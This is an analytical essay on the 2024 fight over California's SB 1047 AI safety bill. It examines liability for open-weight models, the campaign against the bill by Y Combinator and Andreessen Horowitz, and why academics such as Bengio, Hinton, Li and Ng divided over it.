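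| Committee text, 18 June | Those using up to 3 × 10^25 operations | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled |
| Final, August | Those using up to 3 × 10^25 operations, though the wording suggests only if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million | Training, and any covered model or derivative the developer controlled |

### Who pays when a stranger misuses an open model?

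Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model and publishes the weights in 2026. A stranger spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals, then has it carry out a cyberattack on a power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

Under the final text, the stranger would have had no duties, because someone who fine-tuned a covered model became a developer only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The stranger would still have faced prosecution and ordinary lawsuits, as they would have without SB 1047.

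Under the bill, the company would be liable only if the Attorney General sued and proved that it had broken one of its own duties, for example by failing to test what fine-tuning could bring out or by releasing the model despite an unreasonable risk. The Attorney General would also have to show that the model had caused or "materially enabled" the attack. Merely giving out information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere would not count. The court would consider the quality of the company's safety protocol, whether staff had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. Under the bill, these considerations were "relevant but not conclusive".

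If the Attorney General won, the civil penalty for a first violation could reach $15 million, or 10 per cent of the computing cost. The larger exposure would be to damages, including punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. The company couldn't use its licence to avoid this liability, because the bill voided any term that shifted it to users in exchange for access. Open-source licences routinely disclaim responsibility for what users do, so this was a significant change for anyone who relied on one.

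The bill's wording might have given the company a defence. Read literally, the final definition counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the stranger's cheap version. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, since it would exempt the easiest modifications to make. The defence would probably be weak anyway, because the company's testing also had to consider later modifications of the original model, and the Attorney General could argue that the original had materially enabled the attack.

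The company's liability would have depended largely on what it knew before release. If it had tested fine-tuned versions carefully and found nothing dangerous, it would have had a good defence even after a disaster. If the tests had shown that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning turned the model into an effective tool for attacks, the company could not have relied on any safeguard inside the model, and reasonable care might have meant keeping the weights private. A company that sold access could have responded to the same finding by checking its customers and monitoring their use. The bill could therefore have stopped the release of an open model when a closed one would have been lawful.

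In his May letter, Wiener argued that liability of this sort already existed. California's Civil Code requires everyone to take reasonable care not to cause injury or property damage, and people harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer. He had also rejected proposals for automatic liability, state licences and private lawsuits under the bill. He was right that critics often wrote as if developers had been immune. But he acknowledged that the law in this area was unsettled, and SB 1047 would have settled part of it against developers by stating that their duty of care extended to versions of their models that other people had modified.

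### Direct costs for those who release models

On 8 August Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which all support open AI development, wrote jointly to Wiener. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains and publishes language models, and Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models. In the letter, which Mozilla (2024) published in full, they praised CalCompute and supported the aim of responsible development, but said the bill needed changes to its "fundamental structure".

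Their main complaint was that developers would have to certify outcomes they could not control. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison overstates the burden, because SB 1047 covered only catastrophes to which the model had materially contributed, and a word processor helps someone write a ransom note barely more than a pen does. The organisations had a stronger objection to the requirement that developers identify tests and results that would give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, including harm from derivatives. The bill's only definition of that phrase was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. A developer of open weights would have been making a promise about models that strangers had not yet made.

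The letter also criticised the bill for defining an open-source model as one that people may freely modify and redistribute, because many developers publish weights with some restrictions on use. But the definition served mainly to describe the work of an advisory committee and did not determine who had duties under the bill. The final text dropped it.

The final text also replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued after the legislature had passed the bill, welcomed many of the changes but still asked Newsom to consider the harm to open source. It singled out only one provision, the new Board of Frontier Models' oversight of the compute thresholds "without statutory requirements for updating thresholds as AI proves safe". The bill's text gives this objection little support, because it required a state agency to update the thresholds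 by January 2027 and every year after that, with the Board's approval, so that they applied to models posing a significant risk. The bill did not guarantee that the thresholds would rise, but it gave the agency no power to remove the $100 million cost floor.

That floor meant very few open-source developers would have had any duties. Wiener told them in May that almost all of them would face "literally no requirements at all", including teenagers who tinkered with open weights at home. The bill's text supports his claim, since even the February version's definition of a developer excluded end users and people who built applications on others' models. EleutherAI and Mozilla were very unlikely to train a model on this scale. Meta was the obvious candidate among American companies that published weights.

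### The fear of losing Llama

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, formally objected to the bill in a June letter to Wiener. He argued that it would discourage the release of open models such as Llama, because developers would fear being held responsible for all the ways other people might use them, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Users had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent advocate of open models, also opposed the bill publicly.

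For everyone else, the danger was how Meta would respond. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes the "ultimate fear" as companies like Meta closing off their models, which would leave nothing for start-ups and others that couldn't afford their own. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li raised a related worry that power would collect in a few large companies. The AI Alliance, an association that IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 other organisations, had voiced concerns in May. In a later statement supporting a veto, it predicted that the bill would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary ones.

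The bill's text doesn't show whether Meta would have stopped releasing its models openly. Meta had an incentive to stop, because each download brought it potential liability and no direct payment. But it also wanted the bill to fail, and warning that it might withdraw popular models was useful for that purpose whether or not the warning was true.

The claim that start-ups would be left with nothing is easier to reject. According to the Assembly committee, the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the compute needed to qualify as covered. The models Meta had already published would have stayed available, and Meta could have kept releasing models below the threshold without any duties. Open-source users stood to lose only free access to future frontier models, though that could still have been a serious loss for a start-up competing with companies that had their own.

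Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six leading open models already came from China, according to a ranking method he had helped devise. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the prediction can be only partly checked. The best open-weight models were Chinese by late 2026 even without the bill, though passing it might have hastened this.

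Some long-standing advocates of free and open-source software, including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, were unpersuaded by the objections. Lessig joined the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell in a letter, reported by TIME, that called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) argued that the backlash rested on a misunderstanding of what the bill targeted, and compared some critics to people who would reject a wildfire bill because it did nothing about floods. The comparison is a good reply to those who wanted legislators to deal with misinformation or discrimination first, as Lofgren did in her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats. It is less reassuring to a developer who depends on what Meta gives away and accepts that the bill was aimed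 at Meta.

A developer who had built something on Llama was like a customer whose supplier faces a new regulation. Wilson's idea of concentrated costs explains why Meta would object, but these developers had nothing to comply with. They feared that another company's decision would deprive them of a free input. This comes close to the unexpected losses that Jacobs and Weaver describe, except that here people organised against a loss that had not happened and might never happen. The bill regulated only a handful of companies, but it could worry anyone who had built on Llama, which greatly enlarged the group with a motive to resist.

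Material interest was probably only part of the motive. Patashnik's work suggests that people also mobilise when a policy seems to slight their values, and Mozilla had campaigned for openness on the internet for 25 years. A bill that treated publishing weights as dangerous could offend people who saw publishing them as a public service, even if they expected to lose nothing.

There is fairly good evidence that particular clauses helped turn these motives into opposition. The Assembly committee called the shutdown requirement "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community", most of whose members would never have had to comply with it. Wiener reported a surge of online criticism that spring, followed by meetings with open-source developers about the definition of a derivative model. But the clauses do not fully explain the opposition, since Mozilla still opposed the bill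 after the legislature corrected the shutdown wording and relaxed the standard of care.

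## Why did start-up founders and investors fight a bill aimed at the largest models?

Two investors in young companies, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), led the public campaign against SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. Y Combinator is a start-up accelerator that gives new companies a small investment and a few months of coaching. Its past participants include Airbnb, Dropbox and DoorDash. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm with more than $35 billion in committed capital. Both argued that the bill would hurt start-ups, although almost no start-up would have had any duties under it.

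The companies that the bill targeted also objected. The Markup reported that Google told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Google would have had to comply with the bill, so its reasons are easy to understand. The investors' reasons are less obvious and depend partly on how close any start-up was to the bill's thresholds.

### Which start-ups would the bill have covered?

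SB 1047 based a company's duties on the models it made, with no exemption for small or young companies. In the California Legislature's 3 July text, the duties applied to a model trained from scratch if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. They applied to fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The final text added the condition that the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million.

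The effect of these numbers on a smaller company depends on the price of computing. If $1 buys 10^18 operations, so that $100 million buys exactly 10^26, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million.

A start-up that paid to use a covered model through an interface would have had no duties, however much it spent. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the supporters' site, similarly promised "little or no new duties" for companies that only build applications. But if a court had ordered the developer to shut the model down, every product that relied on it would have stopped working.

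A start-up that spent $2 million fine-tuning a covered model would have bought about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the compute threshold. One that spent $12 million would have bought 1.2 × 10^25, or 40 per cent of it. Under the final text, the second company would have met the cost threshold but not the compute threshold, and it would have had duties only if it met both.

| Start-up | Training operations it pays for | 3 July text | Final text |
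|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a covered model through an interface | None | No duties | No duties |
| Spends $2 million fine-tuning one | 2 × 10^24 | No duties until computing is 15 times cheaper | No duties at any price of computing |
| Spends $12 million fine-tuning one | 1.2 × 10^25 | No duties until computing is 2.5 times cheaper | No duties until computing is 2.5 times cheaper |

Computing does get cheaper, and opponents relied heavily on this. In its August reply to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years with little rise in cost. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $12 million company would reach the fine-tuning threshold in a little over two and a half years, and the $2 million company in nearly eight. So the worry that the bill would gradually cover more companies had some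 basis for fine-tuning.

Once the bill had a cost floor, falling prices would take models trained from scratch out of its scope instead of bringing more in. A model that needed $100 million of computing in 2024 would cost $50 million after prices had halved, and would no longer qualify. Engine (2024), a non-profit that lobbies for start-ups, overlooked this when it argued that falling costs would undermine the protection the thresholds gave start-ups. That was a good argument against the version the Senate passed in May, which had no floor.

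Opponents also worried that a regulator would move the thresholds. The July text let the new Frontier Model Division reset the compute thresholds for both training and fine-tuning every year from 2027. Andreessen Horowitz complained that this gave the Division "far too much unchecked discretion", and it was right about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had no cost floor, so the Division could have lowered the compute threshold until the bill covered the $2 million company. The $100 million cost floor for training ruled this out for start-ups that trained their own models for less.

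The final text closed most of this gap. Inside Global Tech explains that the agency that took over the job could change the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. The agency could still have covered the $12 million company by lowering the compute threshold for fine-tuning. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a coalition letter, still objected to the agency's power to revise definitions.

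Andreessen Horowitz also forecast that the number of covered models would "likely at least triple within the year", but it counted from three existing models when it should have started from zero. The three were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4, each of which had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations by published figures or estimates. That was the threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these models from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26, and Wiener had pointed out a month earlier that no publicly released model had reached it.

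The letter had better evidence that some models would soon qualify. It cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the compute used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer at 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about ten months. But the developers at that level were Google, Meta and OpenAI. Counting the models that have since passed 10^26 operations would therefore not show whether the law would have come to cover start-ups. That would also require knowing who trained each model and whether the computing cost more than $100 million, and developers seldom publish the cost.

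California's later frontier AI law, SB 53, addresses this problem with a revenue test that a founder can quickly check. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a developer has the full set of duties only if it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a state department may advise the Legislature on changing the law's scope.

### How the campaign unfolded

Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed SB 1047 since February, but start-ups became vocal only around the time of the Senate vote in May, Bloomberg Law reported on 7 June. By then the critics included partners at Andreessen Horowitz and followers of "effective accelerationism", a movement that believes AI should be neither feared nor regulated. Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, had talked to Wiener's office early on but went public because he thought it was not taking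 the community's concerns seriously enough. Wiener held a town hall on 30 May and a separate meeting with founders.

On 19 June Andreessen Horowitz published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with one of its partners, Midha (2024). He said the bill had "blindsided" founders and investors, and asked readers to call their Assembly members and post their objections online, where legislators would see them. He also advised them to read the bill, since "most people just haven't had a chance" to do so.

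Y Combinator's letter followed two days later, signed by more than 140 founders of AI start-ups. It was the accelerator's first public statement on the bill. Gardiner and Korte's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), in Politico's California newsletter, reported that about half of the companies Y Combinator supported were by then related to AI. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* noted that the signatories included companies in healthcare and finance. Start-ups in these fields are more likely to build on somebody else's model than to train one at the frontier.

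Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter "the voice of 'Little Tech' in California". Wiener had presented SB 1047 as rules for a few giant laboratories. If the public came to see small companies as the bill's victims, opposing it, rather than supporting it, could look like standing up to the giants. Lowe said the founders had put the letter together in less than 48 hours. He meant this as proof of a grassroots movement, but it left the signers little time to study a long and technical bill that legislators had amended that week.

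Andreessen Horowitz published its own open letter a few days later, warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", according to Fortune (2024). The firm also set up a campaign website, which the opponents' newsletter From the New World welcomed. The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that the firm hired a lobbyist who was a close adviser to Governor Newsom.

Wiener replied to both investors on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), disputing the claim that the bill had taken start-ups by surprise. He wrote that he had published an outline in September 2023, and that Y Combinator was among the first groups he had asked for advice that year. He was still waiting for detailed suggestions from either investor. Both accounts may be accurate, since a founder could easily have missed a consultation that Y Combinator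 knew about. Wiener later told Fortune that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is" between safety researchers and venture capitalists.

The two sides also disagreed about whether companies could escape the bill by leaving California. Wiener wrote that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. On 2 August Jaikumar Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, replied in a 14-page letter that the bill contained no such condition, and the July definition of a developer indeed doesn't mention California. He argued that courts would presume the law stopped at the state border, so developers could avoid it by moving. He also argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden commerce between the states, but this is difficult to reconcile with his claim that developers could avoid the law by leaving California.

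Engine and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) sent their letters on 6 August. Engine conceded Wiener's point that the bill would cover few developers at first. It liked CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, but wanted the state to create one through another bill. Engine mainly worried that new liability would discourage companies from developing models at all, because start-ups benefit when several developers compete on price and quality.

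NVCA (2024) emphasised what California stood to lose, noting that its AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020 and that the state depended on the taxes investors pay when such companies succeed. The letter also criticised wording that was out of date. It quoted the requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which the 3 July text no longer contained. It placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, although the July text had moved it elsewhere, and it quoted an old formula for the fines. Engine made a similar mistake in criticising a requirement that developers certify a model's safety before training, since by July the first certificate was due 30 days after release.

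### The disputed claims and the text

Some of the campaign's most alarming claims were about what particular clauses meant, so readers can check them against the bill. The table compares four of these claims with the 3 July text. Y Combinator and Midha were writing about slightly earlier versions, so the table includes the older wording where the difference matters.

| Claim | Text |
|---|---|
| Y Combinator: people who write AI software "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" | A senior officer must submit "a certification under penalty of perjury of compliance with the requirements of this section" |
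| Midha: developers must prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes | The safety protocol must give "reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The spring text had required developers seeking an exemption to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
| Andreessen Horowitz: the law would apply to anyone who modifies a covered model "in any way" | A developer is someone who trains a covered model, or who fine-tunes one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
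| Y Combinator: the bill could apply to "Google's search algorithm" | A covered model must exceed 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or meet the fine-tuning threshold |

The claim about jail spread furthest, and Y Combinator's version of it was false. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes California's test for perjury, which requires a defendant to have stated that something was true while knowing it was false. An officer who honestly believed a model was safe would not have committed perjury if a stranger later misused it. Ordinary software developers would not have been at risk either, because only the chief technology officer or someone more senior could sign.

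The bill did carry a criminal penalty, though. Its own summary stated that it expanded the crime of perjury. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* quotes a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that this could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in extra incarceration. When Wiener told Politico that the bill was not "going to send anyone to prison", he too was exaggerating, since an officer who lied could have gone to prison.

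A more careful version of the objection concerned what officers had to swear to. Lengerich told Bloomberg Law that perjury makes sense for statements about the past, but that nobody could know how a judge and jury in ten years would view a prediction about a general-purpose technology. The annual certificate covered both, since an officer had to confirm compliance and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less informative. It cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed too much. The objection was a good reason to drop the perjury clause, as the legislature did in August, but a wrong prediction would not in itself have been a crime.

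The dispute over liability for misuse was less one-sided. Y Combinator argued in a letter, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024), that the law should blame the people who abuse AI tools and not "the developers who create them". SB 1047 did make developers answer for some misuse, including misuse of models that others had modified. But it required reasonable safeguards against catastrophes, and it did not make developers responsible for every harmful use.

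Wiener understated what the July text allowed. His letter assured the investors that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The text made it unlawful to breach any of the main duties, and from 2026 it allowed civil penalties even if no one had been hurt. Only orders to modify, shut down or delete a model required actual harm or an imminent threat. An August amendment brought the bill much closer to his description. Wiener also wrote that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but its fine-tuning test at the time could cover models that cost less.

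Andreessen Horowitz's claim about fine-tuning was based on this real gap but greatly overstated it. The firm's letter said that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", which was literally correct in July, but then concluded that anyone who changed a covered model would have to comply. That confuses two definitions. A lightly modified copy was a "covered model derivative", but the person who modified it was not a developer, and the original developer was responsible for the duties that applied to it. The letter itself quoted the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations in its next paragraph.

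The firm's historical comparisons were worse. Midha's interviewer suggested that by the bill's standards a 1990s Macintosh would have been "regulated as a national security threat", and Midha called this "a great historical example". The firm's August letter compared the bill's thresholds to old export controls on supercomputers, which would now cover a phone that performs 15.8 trillion operations a second. But those controls were based on a machine's speed, whereas SB 1047's thresholds were based on the total operations used to train a model. At that speed, the phone would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

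### Vague wording, investments or deception?

Some of the opposition rested on a reasonable reading of a vague text. Andreessen Horowitz objected to the same loose wording on "reasonable assurance" and shutdowns that troubled open-source developers. It also complained that competitors might obtain confidential safety documents through public records requests, though the final text exempted those documents. The bill required precautions "appropriate in light of the risks", but *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a commentary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that researchers disagree about which precautions those are.

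The bill was vague about what a covered developer had to do, but that can't explain why companies far below the thresholds thought they were covered, because the numerical thresholds were the clearest part of the bill. Y Combinator's worry about search engines came from the bill's very broad definition of artificial intelligence, but a system also had to pass the compute test to be covered.

The investors' financial interests explain more. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in its letter that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI development companies, and that several start-ups it had funded had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. The firm was wrong to equate raising that much with spending it on computing for a single model, but the fundraising does show that it owned shares in companies that might soon reach the bill's threshold. Venture investors also depend on a few companies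 growing enormously, so a rule that affects only the largest developers can reduce the value of a start-up that hopes to become one. Fortune (2024) reported in December that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had later acknowledged that he had a bias as a venture capitalist.

Many founders had a different interest because they depended on models that larger companies gave away. *Open Letter*, a September petition for a veto, lists 228 signatures, including those of partners at Andreessen Horowitz and dozens of founders. Cole Roberts, who ran a healthcare company called Tulip Trials, wrote that the company "would not be able to do our work without open source AI". Andreessen Horowitz gave some support to the fear that suppliers would withdraw, noting that Meta and Apple had recently said they would withhold AI models from the European Union because of its regulations. A founder who relied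 on such suppliers could oppose the bill even while knowing that it exempted their own company.

An argument can be sincere even if the person making it has a stake in the outcome. Midha's stated principle was that there should be "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed at people who misuse models. Someone who believes that would oppose any bill that put safety duties on developers, however well it was drafted. But the belief also suits a firm that invests in developers, and public statements alone can't show whether the belief or the financial interest came first.

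Lovely argues that the campaign was deliberately misleading. The best evidence is that Andreessen Horowitz repeated its claims after Wiener had corrected them. Its chief legal officer had a month to check the text before he signed a letter that misstated the definition of a developer. Brookings lists that claim among several misrepresentations by opponents, though it does not try to establish what the firm believed. But a lawyer writing for a client will often choose the most damaging reading available, and the outdated quotations in the NVCA and Engine letters look more like carelessness than a plan to deceive. The evidence shows that Andreessen Horowitz kept making false statements when it could easily have found out that they were false, but not that it knew they were.

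Most founders who signed Y Combinator's letter were probably sincere. They had two days to sign, and they heard about the bill from an investor they had good reason to trust. The perjury clause was an especially effective argument with founders because a start-up's chief technology officer is often one of them, so the threat sounded personal. In Stokes's research, utilities turned against clean energy laws as they learned what the laws would cost, whereas many founders seem to have turned against SB 1047 after hearing about burdens that would never have applied to them.

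The bill's design therefore mattered more for the founders' opposition than for the investors'. Without the perjury clause, Y Combinator could not have warned anyone about jail, and a revenue test like the one in SB 53 would have made it much harder to tell small companies that they were at risk. The investors' objections depended less on the bill's wording. NVCA (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on 12 September, after the legislature had removed the perjury clause. It objected to inconsistent regulation, compliance costs and liability, and warned that investment would go elsewhere, but did not criticise any provision by name.

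## Why did academic researchers divide over the bill?

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, for their work on deep learning. Bengio and Hinton supported SB 1047, and LeCun opposed it. Colleagues at Berkeley also disagreed. Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, urged Newsom to support the bill, while Ion Stoica was the first to sign the *Open Letter* asking for a veto.

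Fei-Fei Li became the bill's best-known academic opponent. She created ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that helped start the deep learning boom, and co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. On 6 August 2024, she predicted in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024) that SB 1047 would be a "death knell" for academic AI.

Students and faculty of the University of California (UC) signed a letter calling the bill "fundamentally wrongheaded". Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, which opponents of the bill compiled, counts 43 California academics among the signers, along with 21 academics from elsewhere and six people in industry. According to CalChamber (2024), which also opposed the bill, the California signers came from seven UC campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. Those 43 academics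 are a small share of the state's AI researchers, so the letter doesn't show what most of them thought.

### Open models, funding and talent

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings, alter it and repeat one another's experiments. Through a company's interface, they see only the model's outputs, and the company may change or withdraw the model during a study. Few universities can afford to train a large model, so they rely on weights that companies publish. Li asked how universities would train the next generation of AI researchers without access to such models. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor who signed the veto petition, wrote that open models were essential even for "work on AI safety".

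This was the academics' best objection, because the bill could have stopped a company from publishing a model even when it could lawfully have sold access to it. But Li blamed the wrong clause when she wrote that developers would hesitate to build on programs that a "kill switch" might delete. Her description fitted the text the Senate passed in May, but amendments had since exempted copies on other people's machines.

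The UC signers knew that the bill made some allowance for open-weight models but thought the allowance insufficient. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, similarly acknowledged in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that amendments had reduced the harm to open source, but he expected compliance to remain a significant burden.

Li also feared that universities would one day have to comply with the bill themselves. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the thresholds, but she wanted much more public investment in AI, which could push future models above them. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, similarly told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that public organisations, charities or coalitions of researchers might train covered models too. The bill would have covered them only if they spent more than $100 million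 on computing for a single model. A university's model of that size would be no safer than a company's, although a university might struggle more than Google to pay for audits and lawyers.

Other academics worried about losing money and people. Caltech staff and alumni wrote that the bill threatened their ability to advance research. Kenneth Stanley, a former computer science professor, thought researchers might feel unsafe even trying out ideas, which would push their work out of California. William Wang of UC Santa Barbara told Newsom that the bill would divert resources from core academic programmes.

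These were predictions about how people would react, and AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley's economy, predicted the opposite. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the bill's critics in Congress, quotes her view that "reasonable regulation" with a small compliance burden would strengthen the region's advantage. Sunny Gandhi, who wrote the reply, worked for Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, and had an obvious reason to quote her. Neither prediction was tested, because the bill was vetoed.

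### How much evidence does a law need?

The UC signers wrote that the bill "attempts to solve questionably real problems using scientifically unfounded methods". They doubted that AI would cause catastrophes and that anyone could reliably test whether a model was capable of causing one.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, thought the bill wrongly regulated AI technology rather than its applications. Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*, distinguished technologies, which people can use in many ways, from applications, which meet a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, and blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs are applications of it. He argued that if motor makers were liable whenever someone used a motor to do harm, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful, and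 people would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. Ng wanted regulators to judge each application separately, and Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, likewise advised Newsom to "regulate use cases."

This makes sense for a medical AI product, which has an identifiable seller and a purpose that regulators can test it against. It helps much less with the harms SB 1047 covered. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, and nobody planning to make one would submit the project for inspection. If a rule about AI can prevent such an attack, it probably has to apply earlier, to the developer. Ng's comparison also exaggerated developers' liability for misuse, as Y Combinator's letter did. And regulators do sometimes regulate components. In the United States, for instance, aircraft engines need safety certificates separate from the aircraft's.

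The day after Li's article appeared, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig sent a joint letter to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but judged them "probable and significant enough" to justify testing and precautions, and thought some could emerge within years. They noted that aircraft and medicines had become safe through deliberate work by industry and governments. Hinton later joined employees of AI companies in warning that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, in a letter reported in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

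Bengio also answered Li directly. Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, described an open-source model that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale. This broke the developer's terms of use, but the developer could not take the model back. With far more capable models, he argued, society could not wait until after release to act. He wanted a democratic process, not the most reckless company, to decide how much risk was acceptable. He also said that companies should not "grade their own homework". This fits poorly with his praise for the bill's reliance on self-assessment, although the bill would also have required outside audits and let the state sue a developer that neglected its duties.

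Ng and Bengio agreed on many of the facts but drew different conclusions from them. Ng wrote that there was no known defence against fine-tuning that removes an open model's safeguards, so the law should not hold developers responsible for something they couldn't prevent. Bengio argued that because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, developers should investigate the dangers first. Both also accepted that nobody knew exactly what future models could do. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng asked how a developer could certify which harms a model might cause when leading researchers weren't sure. Bengio and his co-signers saw the same uncertainty as a reason to require tests.

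They did disagree about some facts, including how worrying the existing evidence was. The coalition letter published by the R Street Institute said that nobody had yet misused a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause mass casualties. Gandhi replied that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons, and that researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system that could do basic web hacking. These statements are compatible, because a model can have dangerous abilities before anyone uses them to cause a disaster. Neither statement could settle what the models covered by the bill would do, because those models were "not yet known to exist", according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis.

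The harder disagreement was over whether to legislate before there was strong evidence. Legislators who act on weak evidence may impose needless burdens, but if they wait for strong evidence, the disaster they wanted to prevent may be what provides it. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, warned of both mistakes in a passage that the California State Assembly quoted in 2025. Bengio had a good argument that waiting was the worse mistake for open models, because nobody can undo their release. But without some minimum standard of evidence, legislators could justify almost any restriction by imagining a terrible enough harm.

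The four professors argued that if the risks were really science fiction, companies should have no objection to being accountable for them. This weakened their case, because companies would have had to pay for tests and audits even if the danger never materialised, and researchers would have lost access to any models that developers withheld as a precaution.

The professors also predicted that rejecting the bill's basic measures would look like a worse mistake within a year, once more capable models appeared. In a 2025 press release, Senator Scott Wiener's office cited frontier companies' reports of "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". The reports support the professors' expectation that models would become more capable, but don't show that SB 1047 would have reduced the danger.

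Some researchers proposed gathering better evidence before regulating further. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), a September roadmap from Dawn Song of Berkeley and her collaborators, recommended more research on risks, more transparency from developers and monitoring of models after release. After the veto, Ng praised the roadmap in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) and called for regulation based on "science, not science-fiction". But SB 1047 would have produced some of this evidence through mandatory tests and incident reports, so anyone who wanted more evidence had a reason to support those requirements, even if they objected to the bill's liability provisions.

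Doubts about catastrophic risk would have applied to almost any bill on the subject, but the worry about open models depended much more on particular clauses. In 2025, Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that AI scholars were backing a voluntary testing bill in Sacramento, and that less ambitious proposals were winning support from opponents of SB 1047. This suggests some critics would accept a different design, but support for a voluntary scheme is weak evidence of this because the scheme forces nobody to do anything.

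### CalCompute, a benefit without a budget

Li complained that universities had far less data and computing power than large technology companies, and called for "doubling down on public-sector AI investment". But her article did not mention CalCompute, a proposal for this kind of investment.

The bill's supporters had tried to draw attention to its plan for a public computing cluster. On the day of the Senate vote, Economic Security California Action (2024), one of the sponsors, announced the plan under the headline of its press release. An early version of *SB 1047* had called for "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform".

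The late version of the bill offered much less. A consortium would write a framework for the CalCompute cluster and report by 1 January 2026, but only if a budget act provided the money. The R Street Institute's coalition rightly complained that this was "a mere feasibility study" that might never lead to anything. Senator Scott Wiener nevertheless continued to present CalCompute as a finished benefit. After the veto, his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* described it as a cluster that the bill had "established" to give researchers and start-ups cheap computing.

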